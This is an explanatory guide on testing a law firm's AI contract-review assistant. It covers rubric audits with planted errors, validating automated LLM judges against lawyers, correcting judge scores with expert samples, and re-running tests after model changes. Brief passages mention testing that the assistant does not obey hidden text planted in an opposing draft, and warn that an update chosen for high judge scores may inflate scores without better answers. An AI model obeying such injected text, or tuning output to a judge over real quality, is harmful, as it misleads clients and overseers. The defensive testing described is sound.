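Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to add a criterion to the rubric for each of the 13 error types. In a sample of HealthBench, the judge used these criteria to catch 90.6% of the invented evidence, 86.4% of the unnecessary referrals to urgent care and 61.8% of the wrong treatments. But the judge now had a description of exactly what to look for, which it would not have in ordinary use. It also marked real studies as invented, especially those published after its training ended. In law, a criterion against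 invented cases would have the same weakness unless the marker could look the cases up.

The other remedy was to have a model split each answer into claims, search for evidence and decide whether each claim had support. In a test on 380 pairs whose scores had not changed, the model identified the planted error as a claim to check in 88.7% of pairs and flagged it as unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors overall.

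The method also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of those flags may have been correct. Either way, a firm that sent every flagged answer to a lawyer would send more than half of its ordinary answers. The method may work better in contract review, where most claims can be checked against one document instead of the open web.

Planted errors are more clear-cut than real ones, so a rubric that catches them may still miss the mistakes a system makes. The originals may also have contained errors. The test is still one of the cheapest ways to find a gap in a rubric. The Oxford team paid $1,136 for model use across all its experiments on the three sets, though the clinicians gave their time for free.

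For the haulage case, the specialist can do it by hand. They start with an answer that meets all six criteria, make one change at a time and hand the versions to the associates among ordinary answers:

| Change to a good answer | What should happen | Result with the six criteria |
|---|---|---|
| "£4,000 a month" becomes "£40,000 a month" | Score falls | Falls |
| The advice to narrow the sole-remedy wording disappears | Score falls | Falls |
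| The answer adds that the client can leave on 30 days' notice, when the contract requires 90 | Score falls | Unchanged, because no criterion covers notice |
| The answer cites a court decision that does not exist | Score falls | Unchanged, because no criterion covers authorities |
| "£4,000 a month" becomes "5% of the monthly fee" | Score stays the same | Depends on whether the associate reads the note |

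The last row tests for the fault that made so many correct physics answers fail. The rubric missed two errors, and adding criteria about notice and authorities would help only with those two. It would be better for the associate to mark the criteria and then, as a separate step, list any false statement that could mislead the client. The specialist can then plant a few new errors to see whether this step catches them.

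### A checklist before the first release decision

The firm can run these checks on its 100 cases before the partner uses a score to approve a release.

1. **Freeze a version.** The engineer saves the cases, rubrics and marking software together under one version number, and attaches that number to every score.
2. **Open the real folder.** The second reviewer works from the exact files the assistant will receive, including scans.
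3. **Test the marking with known answers.** These should include the reference answer, a reworded version of it, a blank answer, and one with the right figures but the opposite advice. If software reads numbers, try "£4,000.00" and zero as well.
4. **Run several strong models.** The specialist rechecks every case that all of them fail, and every case where they agree on an answer that contradicts the reference.
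5. **Review failures and passes together.** Reviewers receive all the failures and at least 20 random passes in one shuffled list, without the marks. If two or more of the passes turn out to be defective, they review the rest. A clean sample of 20 still leaves room for a defect rate of up to 14%.
6. **Record the cause of each failure.** The choices are system, grader, case and uncertain. For a defective case, the reviewer also notes whether the assistant's answer was right.
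7. **Plant about 20 errors in good answers.** Most should be mistakes that have cost clients money, and a few should be harmless changes of wording. The owner decides what to do about every serious error that the markers miss.
8. **Repair, then re-mark or re-run.** A corrected rubric means marking the saved answers again. A changed document or instruction means running the assistant again. Both the old and the new version of the assistant need the same treatment.
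9. **Report both scores.** The partner should see the score before and after the corrections, the result on the cases that appear unchanged in both, and how many passes and failures the reviewers removed.
10. **Set a date for the next audit.** The owner signs off the version and names the events, such as a change in the law, that would bring the date forward.

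## Combining expert ratings with an automated judge

*Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a legal expert can need around 45 minutes to check one answer thoroughly. At that rate, two associates who each marked 100 answers would spend 150 hours between them on every new version of the firm's assistant. An automated judge could mark the same answers in minutes, but the firm would first have to find out how closely the judge's marks match a lawyer's. The firm could then let the judge replace a lawyer, or have lawyers rate a small sample and use their ratings to correct the judge's.

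### Setting up the judge and splitting the labels

The engineer gives a language model one criterion, the note for the marker, the assistant's answer and the documents. The model returns "met" or "not met" and quotes the passage that decided it. Giving the model one criterion at a time should stop a good impression on one point from raising the marks on others. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) reached the same main conclusions whether the judges read one criterion at a time or the whole rubric at once.

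The specialist then marks some answers without seeing the judge's marks, and the engineer adjusts the judge's instructions until its marks are closer to the specialist's. Adding a few marked examples often helps. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) found that four examples improved nearly every judge tested, while telling the model to reason step by step made the results worse in 45% of cases. The models tested were of GPT-4o's generation, and newer ones may respond differently.

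Labels used to tune the judge can't also be used to test it. Suppose the engineer tries 20 wordings of the instructions on the same 50 labels, and with each wording the judge would agree with the specialist 80% of the time in the long run. If the errors under different wordings are unrelated, the best of the 20 will show about 90% agreement by luck. On new answers, its agreement will fall back to about 80%.

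The firm therefore needs a separate set of labels for testing. Enguehard and colleagues divided 959 questions about contracts into 537 for training and 422 for testing. As with held-out cases, all the answers to one case belong on the same side of the split, and the specialist has to replace any test labels that the engineer has used to rewrite the judge's instructions.

### Testing whether the judge can replace a lawyer

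A common practice is to report the judge's agreement with experts and call it high enough. Calderon and colleagues object that there is no accepted threshold, and that even a good expert doesn't always agree with colleagues. Their alternative annotator test compares the judge with each expert in turn:

1. At least three lawyers separately mark the same 50 to 100 items, and the judge marks them too. An item here is one criterion applied to one answer.
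2. The engineer sets Lawyer A aside and checks, for each item, how many of the other lawyers A agrees with and how many the judge agrees with. The judge gets a point if it does at least as well as A, and A gets a point for doing at least as well as the judge. A tie gives both a point.
3. The engineer subtracts an allowance from A's share of points, because the judge is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.
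4. A paired t-test shows whether the judge's share is higher than A's reduced share by more than chance would explain.
5. The engineer repeats this for every lawyer, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them, which means two out of three.

Suppose the judge does better than Lawyer A on 8 of 100 items, worse on 12 and equally well on 80. Ties give both a point, so the judge has 88 points and A has 92. With an allowance of 0.2 the judge clearly beats A, but with 0.1 it does not (p = 0.09). The allowance is largest for experts because their time costs the most. But their mistakes may also cost the most, so a law firm has reason to choose a smaller allowance.

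Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. With plain instructions, no model passed on two of the three datasets that experts had marked. With better instructions, at least one model passed on nine of the ten. Within the dataset of skin lesion images, the models passed for colour features but struggled with shape. The firm should likewise test the judge separately on figures, legal effects and advice.

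The test has a weakness when nearly all the marks are the same. Take the associates' January marks from the section on disagreement, where each marked 90 of 100 criteria as met, and add a third lawyer who agrees with each of them as often as they agree with each other. All three mark the same 5 criteria as not met, each alone marks another 5 as not met, and all three mark the remaining 80 as met. A judge that marked every criterion as met would do worse than Lawyer A on 5 criteria, better on 5 and equally well on 90, so it would easily pass the test despite finding no failures.

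Something similar happened on a dataset where experts had given summaries the top score for consistency 89% of the time. The only model that passed on consistency was a weak one that also gave top scores freely. Calderon and colleagues offer a reweighted version of the test for when most marks are the same. The firm should still report how many of the lawyers' "not met" marks the judge matched.

### What AltRA-Test changes

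The alternative annotator test needs the same lawyers to mark every item, which they may be too busy to do. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. Each item needs at least three human marks, but these can come from anyone in the pool.

The software draws items at random, with repeats allowed, and takes three human marks for each. It calculates agreement among these marks, replaces one mark per item with the judge's, and calculates agreement again. It does this several hundred times. The judge passes if the replacement increases disagreement by no more than a tenth in at least 95% of the runs.

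The method usually measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, so it would detect the judge that always writes "met". In the January example, alpha among the three lawyers is 0.45, and the allowance is a tenth of the remaining 0.55, or about 0.055. Replacing one lawyer with that judge would lower alpha to about 0.20.

| | Alternative annotator test | AltRA-Test |
|---|---|---|
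| Who marks | The same three or more lawyers mark every item | Any three or more lawyers per item |
| Recommended items | 50 to 100 | At least 100 |
| Allowance | Fixed, 0.2 for experts | A tenth of the lawyers' own disagreement |
| Judge that always writes "met" | Passes in the January example | Fails in the January example |

The advice to use at least 100 items comes partly from simulations in which the researchers knew how error-prone each marker was. With 100 items, 88% of the automated judges that were better than the humans passed, and with 200 items, 98% did. Fewer than 5% of the worse judges passed, however many items were used. Omar and colleagues add that more items are needed when marks are yes-or-no or when each item has few marks. A firm with three marks on each yes-or-no criterion should therefore treat 100 items as a minimum and take them from many different answers.

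On real data, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 if each judge used its best instructions. The outcome depended mostly on the dataset, so a judge that passes on one task may well fail on another. In an image-labelling dataset with known correct answers, 8 of the 9 judges that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because even random marks can pass when agreement is very low. The test also cannot detect errors that the judge shares with the humans. If the lawyers and the judge all accept an answer that misreads Schedule 3, their agreement counts in the judge's favour.

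Some firms will have only one lawyer whose marks they trust. Calderon and colleagues suggest that such firms recruit less expert people and test whether their marks or the judge's are closer to the expert's. The law firm could use this test to compare the judge and the associates with the logistics specialist. A judge that passes could take over an associate's routine marking, but the commercial partner would still settle disputes.

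### What two studies found on legal answers

Enguehard and colleagues built LeMAJ, an automated judge that applies the review steps their four lawyers described. Software turns the judge's findings into a correctness score and a relevance score, which accounts for omissions.

| Dataset | Correctness: correlation with lawyers | Correctness: same score band as lawyers | Relevance: correlation with lawyers |
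|---|---|---|---|
| Private contracts | 0.259 | 95% | 0.370 |
| LegalBench contracts | 0.700 | 88% | 0.354 |

The 95% agreement on the private contracts offers limited reassurance, because almost every answer was correct and the correlation was only 0.259. The LegalBench set contained 20 deliberately faulty answers among 170, which gave the judge more errors to find.

The low correlations for relevance are more worrying for a firm like the one in the haulage case, because an answer that leaves out Schedule 3 should lose marks for relevance. Enguehard and colleagues suggest that lawyers skip answers that score 1 for correctness and at least 0.80 or 0.85 for relevance. They calculate that this would cut review time by up to 50% on the private contracts and 30% on the public ones. But some of the skipped answers may well have serious omissions, since the correlation is about 0.36.

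DeCE, a method from Yu and colleagues at Thomson Reuters, starts from reference answers in which lawyers have separated required information from merely helpful material. A model measures recall by turning the required information into criteria and checking how many the answer meets. It measures precision by splitting the answer into claims and checking how many the reference supports. The combined score, which gives more weight to recall, had a correlation of 0.78 with lawyers' scores, compared with 0.35 for a judge that gave one overall score and about 0.12 for measures of word overlap.

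The comparison is somewhat biased towards DeCE, because the lawyers' scores also consisted of precision and recall. Yu and colleagues gave recall more weight partly because it had agreed better with the lawyers (0.80, against 0.69 for precision), so the same scores helped them choose the measure and test it. The test covered only 100 answers to 20 questions, and one lawyer scored each answer. The gap is still large enough to suggest that checking an answer piece by piece works better than asking for one overall score.

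Lawyers changed only 12% of the 979 criteria that the model had drawn from the reference answers, discarded 0.7% and added 2%. Precision was a harder problem, because an answer could lose marks for citing a good case that the reference didn't mention. Yu and colleagues propose that lawyers review such citations when they recur and add the valid ones to the reference.

### Using a sample of expert ratings to correct the judge

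Both studies used experts' ratings only to check the judge. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes also including them in the final result. The judge rates all N items, experts rate a random sample of n, and comparing the two sets of ratings on that sample shows how far off the judge's average is.

Suppose the firm wants to know what share of last year's 2,000 contract reviews were fit to send. The judge passes 1,680 of them, or 84%. A lawyer then checks a random 65 of the 2,000 and passes 50, whereas the judge had passed 54. The judge's pass rate on the sample was too high by 4 in 65, or about 6 points, so the corrected estimate is 78%. This simple version of the method adds the average difference between expert and judge in the sample to the judge's average over all the reviews. Because the sample is random, the estimate is right on average even if the judge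 is poor, though a poor judge makes it less precise.

Kim's formula gives the number of expert ratings the firm needs:

1/n* = (1/N) × [1 + ((1 − p)/p) × (1 − R²)], with p = n/N

Here n* is the number of expert ratings that would give the desired precision without a judge, and p is the share of items that experts rate. R² is the share of the variation in expert ratings that the judge's ratings predict, which is the square of the correlation between them. (The formula assumes that someone has first converted the judge's scores into the best prediction of the expert's. Subtracting raw scores, as above, can require more ratings.)

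For n* = 200, N = 2,000 and R² = 0.7, the left side is 1/200, so the bracket has to equal 10. This gives (1 − p)/p = 9/0.3 = 30, so p = 1/31, and experts need to rate 65 of the 2,000 items. At a pass rate of around 80%, the margin of error would be about 5.5 percentage points, compared with about 10 if the firm used the same 65 ratings without the judge.

If the judge rates only 400 items, experts need to rate 93. However many items the judge rates, experts need to rate at least n*(1 − R²), which is 60 in this example. The next table adds the legal correlations reported above, as a rough guide to how many expert ratings such judges might save.

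| Correlation with experts | R² | Expert ratings, N = 2,000 | Expert ratings, N = 400 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 (Kim's example) | 0.70 | 65 | 93 | 60 |
| 0.78 (DeCE, combined score) | 0.61 | 84 | 113 | 78 |
| 0.70 (LeMAJ, correctness, LegalBench) | 0.49 | 108 | 136 | 102 |
| 0.35 (LeMAJ, relevance, LegalBench) | 0.13 | 177 | 187 | 174 |

On 2,000 items, a judge as good as DeCE would more than halve the lawyers' work, while one that predicted lawyers' ratings as poorly as LeMAJ did on relevance would save barely a tenth of it. A judge doesn't need to reach a minimum score before it is used, since even a weak one slightly reduces the number of ratings the lawyers must give.

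The correction applies only to the average. It doesn't show which of the other 1,935 reviews the judge marked wrongly, and it is little use for rare but disastrous errors. If one review in 200 contained such an error, a random sample of 65 would include none of those reviews about 72% of the time.

### Sending experts where the judge predicts them worst

An automated judge may predict lawyers' ratings well on whether a figure is right but poorly on whether advice is sensible. Kim therefore suggests dividing the items into groups and having experts rate a larger share of the items in groups where the judge's predictions are worse.

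Kim's example has two groups of 500 items, and the target is again n* = 200. The judge's R² is 0.8 in the first group and 0.3 in the second. The plan with the fewest expert ratings takes 94, with 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101. A badly chosen plan takes 195, with 150 from the first group, where the judge is good, and 45 from the second, where it is weak.

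The gains over equal sampling are modest. Kim found savings of up to 12.9% when R² was 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other, but just over 2% when the values were 0.6 and 0.3. A small firm could reasonably sample everything at the same rate, so that the engineer doesn't have to correct each group separately and weight the results by group size.

The idea came from a study of empathy in conversations. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts and several language models rate 200 conversations on a total of 21 dimensions. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, ranged across the dimensions from 0.17 to 0.86 between the experts' median rating and one model, and from 0.11 to 0.84 among the experts themselves.

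The judge tended to be weakest on the dimensions where experts agreed least with each other (correlation 0.67). Experts agreed well on whether a reply gave practical advice, but poorly on whether it conveyed understanding of the person's feelings. Adding expert ratings where the judge is weakest may therefore mean adding them where experts are least consistent. If the associates also disagree with each other on a criterion, the specialist should rewrite it before the firm pays for more ratings.

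### Choosing items to test the judge itself

The planning formula needs a value for R², which has to come from a pilot. With few labels, chance can make the judge look much better or worse than it is. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, use other language models to choose a more representative pilot:

1. The judge and several other models score every item.
2. Software calculates how closely the judge agrees with the other models overall.
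3. It draws 20 random subsets of the size that experts can afford to rate, and keeps the one in which the judge's agreement with the models is closest to the overall figure.
4. Experts rate that subset, and their agreement with the judge on it is the estimate.

The method assumes that a subset with typical agreement between models will also have fairly typical agreement with experts. Across 15 sets of human ratings, the average error was 18.7% lower than with a random subset, and experts needed to rate about a third fewer items for the same accuracy. In a medical example, experts needed 25 ratings instead of 50, which saved $1,041.67 at five minutes per rating and $500 an hour.

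In individual trials, though, Metric Match beat random selection only 53.8% of the time, and with 50 ratings it had no clear advantage. It also measures the judge's reliability, not the assistant's quality. A firm that used it for the pilot would still need a fresh random sample for Kim's correction, because Metric Match would have chosen the pilot items based on how the models scored them.

### What the correction assumes

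**Kim's method treats the expert's rating as correct.** It uses one rating per item and doesn't account for unreliable experts. If the lawyer who checks the 65 reviews also stops at clause 14, the correction will move the estimate towards that lawyer's mistakes.

The engineer should use a computer to pick the 65 reviews at random. If the lawyer skips long contracts and takes the next one on the list, the correction will be based on the judge's errors on short contracts.

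This calculation assumes that the pilot estimate of R² is sound. If the pilot gives 0.7 but the true value is 0.4, the 65 expert ratings would be only as informative as about 106 ratings without a judge, instead of 200, and the margin of error would be about 7.6 points instead of 5.5. With a pilot of 50 items, an estimate of 0.7 is compatible with a true value from roughly 0.53 to 0.82. Kim recommends planning with a low value. At 0.53, the firm would need about 100 expert ratings, which is the safer number to plan for.

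### When the judge shares the assistant's blind spots

An automated judge can miss an error because it would have made the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used models to mark one another's answers to questions with known solutions. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. The effect was especially strong for models from the same company or family.

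This can distort a comparison between two versions of the firm's assistant. If the new version runs on a model from the same family as the judge, its score may rise partly because the judge misses more of its errors. The lawyers should therefore rate a separate random sample from each version, and the engineer should use each sample to correct that version's score. Enguehard and colleagues used one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the answers and another to judge them, so the two models may well have shared some weaknesses.

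Adding judges from other companies helps less than the number of judges suggests, because their errors overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

Rao and Callison-Burch found that different kinds of automated judge can make the same errors. They compared three language models with Jev, a fast classifier that returns only probabilities for the permitted answers. On the errors Jev was most confident about, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated these errors. Some of the apparent errors may be differences in convention,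 because the human raters and the judges had different instructions. Even so, agreement between two automated judges is weak evidence that both are right.

An expert's rubric reduces the danger. A judge given the criterion "States that service credits are the client's only remedy for late or missed deliveries" doesn't have to find the sentence in Schedule 3 itself. The danger is greater when the judge has to look for false statements that no criterion covers, because it then relies on its own reading of the contract. Lawyers should do more of that work themselves.

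### Which outputs always go to an expert

A lawyer should review an output, whatever the judge's score, if any of these applies:

- The judge fails it on an essential criterion. Automated graders rejected many correct answers in the physics audit, so a failure needs checking before an engineer acts on it.
- The case is one of the rare or dangerous ones, or a missed error could cost the client far more than the review.
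- The judge gives a different verdict on an essential criterion when the engineer runs it again.
- The answer makes a legal point that the rubric doesn't cover.
- Nobody has validated the judge on that type of task, or on contracts under that governing law.
- The previous version of the assistant got the opposite result on the same case.

Lawyers should also review a random sample of all the other outputs, including those the judge passed with high confidence, because no other part of the procedure is likely to find the errors in those.

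The engineer has to score the two groups separately and then combine the results. Suppose the rule sends 300 of the 2,000 contract reviews to lawyers, who pass 180. The lawyers also check a random sample of 65 from the other 1,700, and the judge's pass rate for that group, corrected using the sample, is 85%, or 1,445 passes. The overall pass rate is then 1,625 out of 2,000, or 81%. Averaging everything the lawyers reviewed would give a lower figure, because the rule sends them the most doubtful work. If they passed 55 of the 65, for example, that average would be 235 out of 365, or 64%.

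## Re-running the tests as the system, the field and the models change

A score applies to one version of the assistant, marked by one judge against one version of the cases. A year after the assistant's first release, the law firm has 200 cases instead of 100, its supplier has released a newer model, and the engineers have rewritten the assistant's instructions several times. Last year's score of 80% may no longer apply to the assistant the lawyers use. The specialists don't have time to re-mark everything after each change, so the firm has to decide beforehand which changes require a new run and how large it should be.

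### What should trigger a re-run

| What changed | Example at the firm | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The supplier offers a newer version | Run the full set on the old and new versions |
| The instructions | An engineer asks for shorter answers | Run a small set while drafting and the full set before lawyers get the change |
| The documents it searches | The firm adds a library of practice notes | Re-run the search queries, then the cases that use the library |
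| A tool | New software reads scanned contracts | Re-run every case with scans or tables |
| The law or a guideline | A court rules on sole-remedy clauses | Have a lawyer correct the affected cases, then re-run them |
| The automated judge | Its supplier withdraws the old model | Check the new judge against lawyers' marks, then re-mark saved answers |
| A failure in use | A client finds a deadline that the assistant missed | Reproduce the failure, write a case and run similar ones |
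| Nothing, as far as anyone knows | A quiet month | Run the small set anyway |

After a change in the law, the lawyer has to correct the test cases before the engineer runs them. Otherwise the tests will fail an assistant that applies the current law and pass one that still applies the old law.

The last row is there because suppliers do not always announce changes. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) notes that suppliers update models frequently, sometimes without a new version number. In a small trial for *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that the supplier may have silently changed its infrastructure, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain the failure. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) advises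 operators of industrial systems to fix the exact model version and log it with every decision. This helps a firm trace a known change, but only scheduled test runs can reveal a change the supplier made under the same model name.

Zhou's risk-based framework for regulated software has a similar list of triggers. It grew out of work on an assistant that answers staff questions in a clinical research platform. Zhou recommends freezing a set of high-value cases that covers the main tasks and past failures, and running it automatically whenever the model, the instructions, the search method or a large part of the document library changes. Reviewers then look for new factual errors, weaker refusals, leaks of private data and new bias, and ignore changes that affect only the wording.

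The framework also sorts changes into tiers. A new model supplier or a wider role for the assistant might need the full set plus red teaming, while a minor edit to the instructions might need only the relevant part of the set and some monitoring. The framework sets no thresholds, and Zhou acknowledges that nobody has tested it across several organisations.

A case from April 2026 gives some reason to doubt the lower tier. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how engineers tried to make a wordy new model briefer in the company's programming assistant. They added an instruction that limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between steps to 25 words. Several weeks of testing showed no regressions, so they released it. Four days later they withdrew it. While investigating user complaints about quality, which were partly due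 to two unrelated changes, they had removed instructions line by line and run a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic now runs a broad set for every change to these instructions.

A similar instruction at the law firm could easily lead the assistant to leave out Schedule 3. So I would run the full set before any change, however small, reaches the lawyers, and use tiers only to decide how many answers a lawyer reads.

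### A schedule for the firm

| When | What runs | Who reads the results |
|---|---|---|
| At each change during development | 40 cases, once each: the 15 that must never fail and 25 close to the change | The engineer, who asks the specialist about any failure on an essential criterion |
| Every week | The same 15 cases and a fixed 25 | An associate, if a result has changed |
| Before each release | All 200 cases, three times each, on the old and new versions | The specialist reads every case that got worse and a random 20 that passed on both versions |
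| Every month | No test cases, but a random 30 answers from live use | Two associates |
| Every quarter | The automated judge, on newly marked answers | The specialist and the second reviewer, who also review cases that have expired |
| Every year | A full audit of the set | Lawyers who did not write the cases |

Companies that sell legal AI test more often because they change their products more often. Harvey runs a light set of tests every night on the day's code changes, before they reach customers. Thomson Reuters' *Legal AI Benchmarking* (2024) reports more than 1,500 tests a night for CoCounsel. The company's lawyers review the failures and spot-check the passes to see whether the automated marking still agrees with theirs.

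For the 25 cases close to the change, the firm can use an idea from *CASPER* (2026), which groups test cases and first runs the groups a change is most likely to affect. If the engineer has replaced the software that reads tables, cases with price schedules should come first. This approach suits early runs better than release decisions, because the engineer may be wrong about what the change affects.

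*Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) proposes that developers declare what an update should affect before they make it, then measure how often decisions changed outside that area. If the engineer says that an update concerns only tax questions, and the results change on 6 of 150 other cases, the "leakage" is 4%. Leakage includes improvements, so a lawyer still has to decide whether the six changes did any harm.

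### Comparing two versions on the same cases

Suppose the engineer runs the old and new versions once each on all 200 cases, and the number of passes falls from 160 to 153:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 148 | 12 |
| Old version fails | 5 | 35 |

The coin-toss calculation used earlier for the twelve-to-seven split is called the exact McNemar test. Here it sets aside the 183 unchanged cases and gives the chance of five or fewer heads in 17 tosses:

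(1 + 17 + 136 + 680 + 2,380 + 6,188) / 2¹⁷ = 9,402 / 131,072 ≈ 0.072

The numbers in the bracket are the numbers of ways to get zero, one, two, three, four and five heads. Doubling the result, to allow for an equally uneven split in the other direction, gives a p-value of about 0.14. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the firm can't conclude that the new version is worse.

It can't conclude that the new version is just as good, either. The fall is 3.5 percentage points with a margin of error of about 4, so the true change could be from a fall of 7.5 points to a rise of half a point.

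The specialist should read all 12 new failures whatever the p-value, because the test weights every case equally, regardless of why it failed. If four of the 12 answers missed a term in a schedule, that would suggest a single fault that could cost clients money, and five better-worded summaries would not make up for it. Reading all 12 takes three hours at 15 minutes each.

Some of the 12 may be due to chance, since the assistant's answers vary from run to run. The engineer can estimate this variation by running the old version twice. If those two runs disagree on 15 cases, 17 changes between versions are about what chance would produce, but if they disagree on only three, the update has probably had a real effect.

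The next step is to run both versions several more times on all 17 changed cases. Re-running only the new version on the 12 failures would flatter it, because a case that failed by bad luck will often pass the next time. Five fresh runs of each version might produce patterns like these:

| Case | Old version | New version | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole remedy in a schedule | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | A real regression |
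| Redrafted indemnity clause | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | Both versions are unreliable on this case |
| Notice period | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | Too little evidence, so run it more often |

If the engineer runs the full set several times, they should calculate each version's pass rate on each case, subtract one from the other, and test whether the average of the 200 differences is further from zero than chance would explain. Running the 200 cases five times still gives a sample of 200, not 1,000.

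Lawyers can skip some of the marking when answers are short and fixed. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) uses the fact that when two versions give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong. If the versions agree on 95% of look-ups, their accuracy can't differ by more than 5 points, and a lawyer need only check the other 5% to find out which is better. The method does not extend to marks from an automated judge. Two reviews of the haulage agreement will never match word for word, and even if the judge passes both, one may contain an error the judge missed.

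### Cases that must never fail

The firm may choose a few cases where one failure is enough to stop a release. For example, the assistant must not obey hidden text in the other side's draft or reveal one client's terms to another. Zhou describes testing for leaks with software alone, by planting invented names and record numbers in the documents and checking that none appears in an answer where it does not belong. The firm might add the haulage case to this group, because a client has already lost money on a similar clause.

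*CASPER* argues that a single failure is less informative for a language model than for ordinary software, because the model sometimes gets things wrong by chance. That is a good reason not to overreact to one failed summary. But if the assistant reveals a client's prices in one of five runs, the firm has learned that this can happen, and averaging the results would obscure that.

The list has to be short. With 15 such cases and five runs of each, an assistant that passes each run 99% of the time would fail at least once in 53% of release tests (1 − 0.99⁷⁵). Engineers who see half their releases blocked will be tempted to re-run the tests until everything passes, which makes the rule worthless. The owner should set the number of runs in advance and require an explanation for every failure.

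Five passes in a row on one case are still compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%, so where a single failure would be a disaster, the firm also needs a safeguard outside the model, such as software that keeps each client's documents separate.

### How Thomson Reuters moved a product to a new model

In *Efficiently evaluating LLMs for legal tasks*, Thomson Reuters describes screening new models in three stages so that lawyers spend time only on the promising ones. The first stage removes weak models using more than 10,000 automatically marked questions, many of them from public benchmarks. In the second, the remaining models attempt tasks such as summarising contracts, and another model marks their answers against criteria that an expert has written for each test case. In the third, lawyers compare the answers of the models that are left with those of the model already in use, on the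 most important cases and some unusual ones.

*From Testcase to Trust* (Alexander and Nodler, 2025) describes a planned switch to a new model in CoCounsel's document review tool. Before the switch, an attorney compared the two models' scores in a test environment that customers could not access. One test case, a question about which medications a patient was currently taking, consistently scored 1 out of 5 on the new model. The answer listed drugs that the patient had stopped taking and missed the only two current ones, both forms of aspirin.

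The attorney explained to the engineers what a good answer would contain. They rewrote the instructions several times. After each rewrite, the attorney re-ran part of the set, and other attorneys reviewed answers independently. In the end, the case scored 4 out of 5 and passed 99% to 100% of the time. Other cases that had sometimes failed for the same reason now passed every time. After the release, the attorney kept running tests several times a day.

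The team was right to work on the case that failed most consistently. A few runs will show whether a fix has helped a case that used to fail every time, but a case that fails one time in ten would have to pass 29 times in a row before the team could be reasonably sure that anything had changed. However, the engineers adjusted the instructions to fit this case, so its later passes are weak evidence of how the system handles documents they had not seen. Alexander and Nodler give no results for unseen cases, and theirs is a company's account of its own product.

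### What the FDA asks when a medical device changes

Makers of medical AI face the same problem with a regulator involved. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer seek approval for future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The agency set out what such a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and issued the current version in August 2025. The guidance is not binding. It asks for three documents:

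1. A description of the specific changes that the manufacturer plans to make.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and introducing them. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission for each. In slides on the proposal, the FDA specifies that the protocol should include acceptance criteria set beforehand by the manufacturer.

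Generative AI is harder to fit into this scheme. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. According to an FDA press release, the paper discusses combining benchmarks with clinical confirmation before a device reaches patients, then monitoring the device in proportion to its risk. The paper is not guidance and does not change policy.

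*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out a gap in both documents. The guidance calls for test data that developers can't see and reference standards that the manufacturer can justify, but it sets no validation thresholds for automated judges. The discussion paper suggests re-running the benchmarks on modified devices, but does not say what evidence a manufacturer needs for an update it chose because a judge scored it highly. The article proposes that clinicians evaluate such updates independently.

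Law firms can use both ideas without a regulator. Before changing anything, the engineer can write a page stating what should improve, what should stay the same, which tests will be used, what the pass marks are, and how to restore the old version. If the engineer tried ten sets of instructions and kept the one the judge scored highest, lawyers should mark a fresh sample of the answers it produces, because it may have raised the judge's scores without improving the answers.

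### When the judge itself changes

A newer model is not always a better judge. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama grade passages from 0 to 3 for relevance to search queries. They kept the instructions the same and compared the grades with those of human assessors.

With one set of instructions, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement from 55.8% to 35.6% on one dataset and from 60.3% to 38.7% on another. Across both datasets, 28.0% of grades went from right to wrong. The paper describes the 28.0% as a share of the older model's correct grades, but agreement could fall by more than 20 points only if it is a share of all grades. On that reading, the newer model wrongly graded about half of the answers the older one had graded correctly.

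An upgrade that made a judge more accurate overall could still turn some correct grades into wrong ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with people more often than version 3.1 did, yet 5.7% of grades went from right to wrong. Small updates sometimes reversed far fewer correct grades, with only 2.3% going from right to wrong between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash. A law firm shouldn't expect these exact figures, because marking a legal answer against an expert's yes-or-no criterion is a different task and probably produces more consistent grades. It should still test any new judge on answers that lawyers have already marked.

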